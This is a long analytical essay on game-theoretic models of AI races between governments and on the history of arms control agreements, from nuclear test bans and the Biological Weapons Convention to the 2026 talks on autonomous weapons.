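So far both sides have had the same p. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of disaster at 0.3 and B at 0.7. A builds regardless of what B does. If B knows what A believes, it expects A to build and so builds as well, because it estimates that it would get −8 by building and −10 by holding back. One optimistic government is therefore enough to start a race, even though B would have held back if A had.

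If B became more worried and put the chance at 0.95, it would hold back, but A would build alone. Warnings about a technology therefore do the most good when they reach the least worried government that could build it. The more governments there are that could build it, the more likely it is that at least one will be optimistic.

Governments are likely to disagree honestly about who is ahead in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could study the same systems and both expect to win.

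### Who gains from building

A country's leaders do not necessarily gain or lose when the country does. Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. A reader of the forum post suggested that superintelligence could save a leader from dying of old age.

Both the size of the prize and the fear of disaster can differ in this way. In the game above, a decision-maker who valued victory at 30 instead of 10 would build alone at any risk below 72.5%. One who still valued victory at 10, but counted disaster as a loss of only 2 because they expected to have left office before it happened, would do so at any risk below 75%. The limit for the country is still 45%.

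*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar claim about states as a whole. It treats defeat by a rival as an immediate risk and loss of control over AI as a more distant one. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and safety work slows the growth of that capability. Each side therefore cuts safety work to the minimum, which the paper describes as a prisoner's dilemma. But the formula has no term for a disaster, so the conclusion is largely built in. Governments do neglect distant dangers, and the result would hold if they neglected this one completely.

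A leader's private interests can also favour caution. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup more likely. A president who might not be one of those people has a reason to hesitate.

Building alone may also be worth less than the game assumes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. But in the arms race above, with no risk of disaster, a failed project lowers a state's payoff by only 1, so sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time before building alone stopped being worthwhile. A less reliable threat would deter a state if failure meant a larger loss or if the sabotage might lead to war.

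That risk of war makes it doubtful that sabotage would lead to restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, models the rivalry between the United States and China. In the simplest version, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The countries might cooperate only when the model includes dangers that threaten both.

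### Racing with more or less care

A state that decides to build can still choose how careful to be. Grace modeled this choice in a spreadsheet. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and its chance of finishing first depends on how much it puts into capabilities compared with its rival. Each also benefits from a fraction of the other's safety work. In a second version, the players choose how fast to go, and the amount of safety work is fixed.

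Grace gives an example in which the best choice in the model is to put everything into safety, though most people would expect racing to be right. An unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. Putting everything into safety cuts a player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, and the rival gets only half the benefit of that safety work. But the rival then wins with an AI that is halfway to full safety, which is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one.

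The result depends on the rival being able and willing to use the other side's safety research. Grace has a low opinion of her models and claims only that it is far from obvious whether a player should go faster or slower.

An older paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), contains the best-known model of this trade-off. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams.

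Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it wins one time in n, and when it does, the extra risk of disaster is ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

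Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case where each team knows its own capability and the case where every team's capability is public. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when μ is 2. An enmity of 1 means that a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
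| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, knowing where the teams stand makes it more dangerous, because teams that know they are close together cut safety to get ahead, which they have less reason to do when they know nothing about their positions.

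That result depends on the rule that even the smallest lead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck by adding a number, m, that sets how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if m is 2 and 99% of the time if m is 50. They found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. But unless leads are very decisive, a race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, because rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart. So secrecy about progress is a poor general rule, though openness could do harm when even a small lead is almost certain to win.

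The behaviour of the state in second place also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time and can use it before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, the laggard uses the risky technology because it has no other way to win, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are less hostile, or the laggard is too far behind to have much chance, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. Keeping a hostile rival just behind could therefore be more dangerous than a tie or a large lead. Safety research can also backfire in this model by making a dangerous version of the technology just safe enough to tempt a state into using it.

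*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, gives some support to the point about laggards. Players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. When their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. Two unsafe players earned 2 each, and two safe players earned 1 each. Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of losing everything at the end, including any prize. Before accounting for that risk, two players who always chose unsafe development could expect 68 each, while two who always chose safe development could expect 59 each. Once the risk passed about 13%, both players were worse off if they always chose unsafe development than if they always chose safe development.

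Falling behind in the game made people more likely to develop unsafely. But each player's risk fell only on that player, whereas the disasters in the other models harm both sides. AI models also proved to be poor stand-ins for people. When *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with leading language models, the models followed more extreme policies than the human players had.

### How far away the finish is

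Most of these models treat the race as a single decision, but governments can change course many times before anyone finishes. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) studied both single and repeated decisions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. Their model assumes that someone will build AGI, and two countries choose between a steady pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk.

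The first country to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance of finishing first falls from 0.5 to x. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the extra danger. If its rival doesn't speed up, a country that does gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, for example, it becomes an assurance game when c rises above 1.6. Sharing the benefits of AGI more widely would raise B and so make restraint easier.

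In this model, a country always wants to speed up if its rival does, however large c is, because the rival has already imposed the cost on both. That makes the model more pessimistic than Grace's about very dangerous technologies. It also models slowing down and doesn't directly cover stopping.

When the countries choose again in each round, they also earn something from ordinary AI along the way. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. Let C be what a country earns in a round when both keep a steady pace, and F what it earns if it alone speeds up. If both countries choose one pace and stick to it, a shared steady pace is stable when

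[h / (1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Suppose the second bracket equals 10. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, a steady pace has to earn only about 0.5 more than speeding up. If the chance is 50%, a steady pace has to earn 10 more.

When speeding up offers a net advantage, restraint is easier while AGI seems far away and harder as it gets closer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the same point without the mathematics. He thought that a country months behind could fall behind permanently, so any arms control around the arrival of superintelligence would be "extremely unstable". The threat of retaliation also weakens near the end of the race, since the winner may no longer need its rival's cooperation. If this is right, states that want an agreement should make it early, even though the danger will be harder to demonstrate then.

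*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two states can race to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of losing control of it, or pause to make it as safe as possible. The outcome depends largely on how bad losing control would be compared with how good winning safely would be. The table gives the thresholds for equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas. The states are in an assurance game between the two figures in each row.

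| | Both race if losing control is less bad than | Both pause if it is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

An extinction would surely be more than nine times as bad for a state as winning would be good, so on these figures both should pause. But the model gives pausing few drawbacks. A state that pauses still has a chance of winning, and if both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence and neither loses anything from the delay. A ban lasting decades would have greater drawbacks. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived danger is rising, but they rely mainly on statements by experts, American opinion polls, and Western and international safety initiatives, which reveal little about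 what Chinese leaders believe. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Unequal states may behave differently. Suppose one state would win 95% of the time if both took the same care, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty. The leader then does best to pause whatever the other state does. Its caution gives the laggard a small chance to overtake, so the laggard does best to race unless losing control would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

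The leader could offer the laggard something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something it values by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

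## Arms agreements between rivals, from nuclear tests to autonomous weapons

Rival states have signed dozens of agreements to limit weapons and have kept many of them, although no court could punish a state that cheated. In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued that this happens largely because governments expect to keep dealing with each other. A state that breaks a promise today may gain less than it loses when its rival responds in later years.

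Suppose that two states each get 3 a year while both hold back and 1 a year while both arm. A state that arms alone gets 5, and its rival gets 0. In a single year this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if the cheated state arms from then on, the cheat gains 2 for every year it goes unnoticed and loses 2 in every year after that. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, and n the number of years its rival takes to notice. Keeping the promise is at least as good as breaking it when

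wⁿ ≥ 0.5

If the rival notices cheating within a year, w has to be only 0.5, so even a very short-sighted government would keep its word. If the rival takes five years to notice, w has to be about 0.87. Governments that would keep an agreement when cheating is detected quickly may therefore break it when detection is slow.

Axelrod and Keohane listed reliable information, quick feedback, long time horizons and fairly regular stakes, but not goodwill, among the conditions that help states cooperate. Cooperation is also easier when few states are involved, because it is easier to tell who cheated and to punish only that state. Axelrod's best-known example is the Western Front in the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often held their fire at mealtimes and retaliated when the other side broke the pattern.

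The threat of retaliation would not restrain a state that expected to win everything by cheating successfully once, as in a race that is nearly over.

### Why inspection can prevent an agreement

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals often cannot agree on the inspections needed to catch cheating early. An inspector who checks a military base for forbidden weapons also learns how to attack it. Too little inspection leaves the monitoring state unsure whether its rival is cheating, but after too much, that state may do better by using what it has learned to fight a war or pursue an arms race than by keeping the agreement. When this trade-off between transparency and security is severe, no amount of inspection suits both sides.

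A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how that can happen. State B has promised not to build a weapon. The agreement is worth 10 to B, and its collapse would leave B with 0. A secret programme would cost 3 and have a 30% chance of producing the weapon, which would be worth 40. If the programme fails, the monitoring state, A, catches B with probability d and the agreement collapses. Otherwise B keeps its 10. By cheating, B can therefore expect

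0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × (1 − d) × 10 − 3 = 16 − 7d

B keeps its promise if this is no more than 10, so A has to catch cheating at least 86% of the time.

Suppose that A's spies and satellites would catch B cheating only 40% of the time. Inspectors can raise that rate, but every 10 percentage points they add also gives A military information worth 1, and A would break the agreement to exploit information worth more than 5. Inspection is then safe for B up to a detection rate of 90%, and the two sides can settle on any rate between 86% and 90%. If every 10 points gave away information worth 2, inspection would be safe only up to 65%, which is below the 86% minimum, so they could not make an agreement.

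Coe and Vaynman give a nuclear example of the difference. Inspectors could check a ban on making fissile material (the uranium or plutonium used in bombs) by visiting a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. If states could make the material freely and had promised only not to turn it into weapons, inspectors might have to search many military bases, because the weapons work is quick, needs little space and looks like testing conventional explosives.

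States can limit arms without inspections when they can see enough from outside. In the 1920s a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of one. The naval treaties signed at Washington and London limited large warships without inspections, and they restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s. Armies and air forces were harder to limit because states could quickly call up reservists and convert airliners into bombers. France wanted inspectors, but Britain objected that they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Satellites later made missile silos as visible as battleships had been. Coe and Vaynman credit this for the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in 1972, after an American proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964.

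Mobile missiles could still evade satellites by moving at night. When the superpowers began negotiating over medium-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time. They later decided they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see American stealth technology and radar. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Americans devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

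The trade-off can also cause a war. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, particularly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for both his personal security and hiding the weapons programmes. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam, so he had good reason to fear what inspectors might learn. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. That may be too confident, because Iraq intended to restart its programmes once sanctions ended.

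The arms races studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, though they are few and very large. Officials can also use secrecy as an excuse to refuse limits they dislike for other reasons. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet leaders concluded that their generals resisted inspectors more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. New technology will not necessarily ease the trade-off between monitoring and security. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI could help states check compliance, but that the same information could give them a military advantage.

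### Nuclear tests, nuclear weapons and germs

In the Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted a ban on all tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans asked for seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviets offered two or three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The remaining ban was easy to police from a distance, because an explosion in the open air gives off a flash, a pressure wave and radioactive debris.

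The treaty therefore needed no inspectors, and it still allowed underground testing, which was a good substitute. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. They could no longer test their largest bombs or observe how high-altitude explosions affected radar, but they went on improving their weapons. France and China, which had not signed, continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did far more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race.

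Non-proliferation required a bigger sacrifice, though mostly from weaker states. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except the five early nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear plants. These plants usually hold few military secrets, so the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe is fairly mild. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

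Many of the states that held back from building nuclear weapons relied on a powerful ally instead. Germany and Japan, for example, could have built them but had American protection. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, write that of the arrangements states could use to control a powerful military technology, only non-proliferation has a strong historical precedent. They think it worked because the superpowers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. The superpowers also gained, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserved their lead over other states.

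A substitute for a weapon can fail if it depends on other governments. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine had never had full control of the warheads, so nobody can be sure that keeping them would have protected it, but the episode has made such assurances harder to believe. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect countries like Ukraine may want nuclear weapons as the old security guarantees weaken.

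The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further on paper, because the great powers themselves promised to give up a whole class of weapons. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs for use in war. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969. Germs are unpredictable and can infect the side that releases them, and nuclear weapons were a more reliable way to threaten mass death. British analysts, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, thought that biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".

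The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it almost at once. It built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, partly hidden behind a civilian drug agency called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No senior scientist defected from the programme until 1989, and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

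The agreement survived even though its members could not detect cheating for well over a decade, whereas the reasoning at the start of this section implies that it should have collapsed. The United States did not restart its own germ weapons programme even after the accident at Sverdlovsk made it suspicious. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: the signatories did not regard a violation as a critical threat. American nuclear weapons deterred a Soviet germ attack whether or not the Soviets had kept their promise.

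The convention may still have done some good. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that hardly any government now admits to having biological weapons and that scientists could not openly work on them. He thinks the convention has probably reduced the weapons' influence on world affairs, though he concedes that nobody can know what states would have built without it. The Soviet case suggests that stigma had much less effect on secret work inside a closed state.

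### Has any great power given up a weapon it could not replace?

The test ban and the germ-weapons convention both left the major powers with alternatives that served nearly as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues searched arms control treaties going back to the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready military substitute.

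They dismiss the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit, because the superpowers had already largely lost interest in putting weapons there. Anyone could watch for violations, and the treaty limited where states could place weapons but did not stop states from developing them.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is harder to dismiss. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few interceptors at fixed sites, so each left most of its population undefended against the other's missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the treaty as a limit on deployment, but it also prohibited developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. It lasted thirty years. No other technology could have replaced a working missile defence, although each side could still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate.

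Their better reply is that missile defences did not work well enough to be worth much. They cite the judgement that such systems would have wasted a great deal of money without changing the balance of power. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when the technology had begun to look more promising. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) also describes how the treaty's creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and military advantage at the same time. A state that signs a treaty partly to gain an advantage may not have restrained itself much.

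Battleships are another possible counterexample. In 1922 a navy's strength depended on them more than on any other kind of ship, and Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to scrap some and not to start building new ones for ten years. Nobody then knew that aircraft carriers would replace them. But all three countries kept large fleets of battleships, and built cruisers and submarines in the meantime. They had agreed to limit a weapon, which is much easier than agreeing to ban it.

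Under the INF Treaty, the two superpowers gave up an entire class of weapons they had already paid for and deployed, destroying nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. Both had obvious substitutes, because missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and longer-range missiles in silos, could hit many of the same targets. But the treaty is evidence against the same paper's related claim that major powers have been unwilling to allow invasive monitoring. For thirteen years, American inspectors were stationed at the gates of a Soviet, and later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk, while their counterparts monitored a plant in Utah. Russia and the United States have also let international inspectors check the destruction of their chemical weapons.

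None of these cases clearly refutes the main claim, but "ready substitute" is loose enough to fit almost any treaty. States that agree to give something up nearly always have some other way to defend themselves, which a historian can later call the substitute. To test the claim fairly, someone would have to say before a negotiation which weapons had no substitute, and then see whether states agreed to limit them.

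Few technologies would qualify, either. The clearest case is the atomic bomb just after 1945, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan's strict monitoring and sanctions and built its own bomb. That precedent is discouraging, but it is only one case, and it came as the wartime alliance was breaking down. The lack of examples therefore shows that such an agreement would be new, but much less about how likely one is. The claim also covers only agreements, and governments can hold back without one.

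### What happens when the threat rises

Substitutes for a banned weapon can lose their appeal when a neighbour becomes more dangerous. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans landmines designed to be set off by people, and a 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. Most European countries joined both. Few of them expected to defend their borders against an invasion at the time, but that changed with Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine in 2022.

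| State | Treaty it left | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania was the first country to leave the cluster-munitions treaty. Its government argued that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania needed every means of deterring an attack. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, saying that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly. Finland gave similar reasons and pointed to Russia's heavy use of mines. Because Ukraine was at war, it could not complete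 a withdrawal until the fighting ended, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension.

All five states that withdrew from the landmine treaty border Russia. Someone who expects rivalry to override arms agreements would have predicted this, and the five were democracies that had supported the ban. Nobody had caught a treaty member cheating. The danger came from Russia, which had never joined, so even the most careful inspections would have made no difference. About 160 countries remain in the treaty, and the pressure that led these five to leave has had little effect elsewhere.

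The withdrawals were also open and lawful. Each government gave six months' notice, so others could respond before it had any new mines. That delay matters little for landmines but could matter a great deal for a weapon that took years to build.

Agreements between the largest nuclear powers have fared worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and its predecessors produced major agreements every few years for decades, then none for more than 25 years. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the treaties on medium-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights had already collapsed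 by the time Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency arrangements in February 2023.

President Putin's explanation closely fits Coe and Vaynman's theory. Ukrainian drones had struck Russia's nuclear bomber bases, and he said the West had helped with the attacks and now wanted to inspect the same bases. He may have wanted to punish Washington for supporting Ukraine. But the level of inspection that had seemed safe in 2010 had become more dangerous for Russia, though the treaty and the weapons had not changed.

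In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's warhead limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. President Trump called it badly negotiated and said he wanted a new and better treaty. Within a week the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. By then both countries had lost the inspections and data exchanges that would have let them check each other's warhead numbers closely.

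An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that states have managed arms control both in tense periods and in calmer ones. The test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the leaders on both sides. They feared a nuclear war that neither would survive, and a treaty could reduce that risk for both. In contrast, Finland and Poland feared an invasion by a particular neighbour, and mines might help to stop one. In the terms of the previous section's games, the first kind of fear makes a shared disaster worse for both sides, while the second makes it worse to be the only one to hold back.

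### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon finds, selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Governments have discussed limits on such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that had earlier banned lasers designed to blind people. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Trager reports that in December 2021, after eight years of talks, the members barely managed to agree on ten more days of discussion.

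The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and few states there defend autonomous weapons. The table shows the votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, on three resolutions expressing concern about these weapons. The counts come from the United Nations and from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

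| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Included Russia and the United States |

The full UN General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). These large majorities are easy to overrate, because the resolutions called for reports and more talks and did not require anyone to give up a weapon, so a government could vote for them and keep buying autonomous drones.

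The American position changed more than the vote totals did. The United States voted for the resolutions in 2023 and 2024, then against the one in 2025. That year it also opposed a broader resolution on military uses of AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voted against it.

In talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United States prefers voluntary standards and wants each state to apply the existing laws of war for itself. Russia says those laws already cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must give weight to states' defence interests as well as humanitarian concerns. Both governments can therefore say they accept legal limits while opposing new ones.

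China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these very narrowly. A weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once launched, kill indiscriminately and be able to learn beyond what its makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would hardly restrict China. A Chinese paper in 2022 distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, of roughly this kind, from "acceptable" ones that remain under human control. China abstained in the 2023 vote.

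Supporters of a treaty had some momentum before the CCW's review conference of November 2026. In September, the CCW's members had agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October, 50 states, including France, Germany, Italy and Brazil but not Britain, called for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 that would end with a draft protocol. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes the plan.

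The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November, a day late. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the final document. The members agreed instead that a group of experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether the instrument will be legally binding only after it has been drafted.

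Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to them. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, names the United States, Russia and Israel, all large arms producers, as opponents.

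The consensus rule made it easy to block a mandate, but majority voting would not have solved the main problem, which is that a treaty does not bind the largest producers if they refuse to join. Autonomous weapons also have few of the features that made earlier bans acceptable. Trager argues that some powerful states saw chemical and biological weapons as less effective than weapons they already had, whereas they expect autonomous weapons to become more useful. The obvious substitute for an autonomous weapon is a remotely piloted drone, but in Ukraine both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone, which gives them a strong reason to let the drone finish its attack alone.

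Cheating would also be hard to detect. The same aircraft can be piloted or autonomous depending on its software, so observing it from outside reveals too little, and a state could change the software after inspectors left. To verify compliance, inspectors would need to examine the code that guides the weapon, but a rival that understood the code might learn how to deceive or disable the weapon. On Coe and Vaynman's account, this is close to the worst case for an agreement, because an inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would reveal too much.

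A narrower agreement might avoid some of these difficulties. Trager suggests allowing a few states to develop the more sophisticated weapons while they all work to stop them from spreading, with security guarantees for states that forgo them. This would give the great powers a reason to take part, as nuclear non-proliferation did, but it would leave the weapons with the states most able to use them on a large scale.

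The states that want a ban could also go ahead without the great powers. In 1996 the CCW failed to agree on a ban on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate one elsewhere, and they had a treaty within about a year. The treaty helped make landmines disreputable even among some states that never signed it, and the United States largely stopped using them for decades. Five governments have since left the treaty, which suggests that members may leave such an agreement when they expect to fight a neighbour that uses the banned weapon.

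## How leaders in different countries come to choose the same policy

Governments can also hold back together without a treaty, because their leaders have come to share an opinion. Hanson thinks this is how regulation usually works. His argument in *The World Forager Elite* runs roughly as follows:

1. Elites all over the world talk to each other and form a shared opinion on whatever interests them.
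2. Elites have enough prestige to overrule the usual experts on a subject, or to pick out the few experts who agree with them.
3. Regulators who depart from what other regulators are doing get far more blame when something goes wrong.
4. So regulators almost everywhere follow the shared opinion.
5. So policy varies much more over time than between countries, because it changes everywhere when elites change their minds.

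Hanson compares this to bands of foragers, who gossiped about a problem until they agreed on what to do. They had no formal rules, but anyone who went against the group lost status. He thinks the worldwide version is fairly new, and that it grew as people came to feel richer and safer, especially in the decades after the Second World War.

The most important premise is that leaders are blamed more for failing alone than for failing with others. Suppose a regulator thinks the usual policy has a 20% chance of ending badly and an alternative has a 10% chance. If the regulator would receive 1 unit of blame for failing with others and 5 for failing alone, the expected blame is 0.2 for the usual policy and 0.5 for the better one. To minimize expected blame, the regulator would switch only if the alternative's risk were below 4%.

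A regulator also gets little of the profit from a new industry, which helps to explain why a country might forgo an advantage that its rivals could seize. But a defence minister whose country falls behind in a new weapon will look negligent, so the premise that fear of blame makes officials cautious applies better to aviation inspectors than to generals.

### Radio, aircraft and the cost of conformity

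Hanson takes his radio example from the economist Thomas Hazlett. In the early 1920s, American broadcasters were starting to gain something like property rights in the frequencies they used. On Hazlett's account, Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, deliberately wrecked this system so he could fix the resulting chaos by putting the airwaves under government control. The power he gained helped him become president.

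Hanson believes other countries then copied Hoover. If so, this is a striking example of a bad policy spreading, but parts of the story are doubtful. In 1926 a court ruled that Hoover had no authority to restrict broadcasters' frequencies, so he may not have had much choice. Britain had required a government licence for radio transmitters since 1904, so at least one major country did not get the idea from him.

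Hanson also says that most of the world copied excessive American rules for aircraft. Here, however, governments had a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose safety standards members must either follow or formally depart from. Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, offered other explanations. One said that rules are introduced after crashes, when grieving relatives and their lawyers demand action. Another expected regulators to gradually adopt best practice, since everyone in the industry knows everyone else. A third replied that a regulator who allows a disaster suffers for it, but asked what would stop regulators from being too strict.

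Hanson thinks conformity is harmful because nobody finds out whether a different policy would have worked better. He complains that in 2020 governments everywhere refused even small experiments with unusual responses to the pandemic, including vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He also thinks governments too often follow well-educated amateurs instead of people who know the subject.

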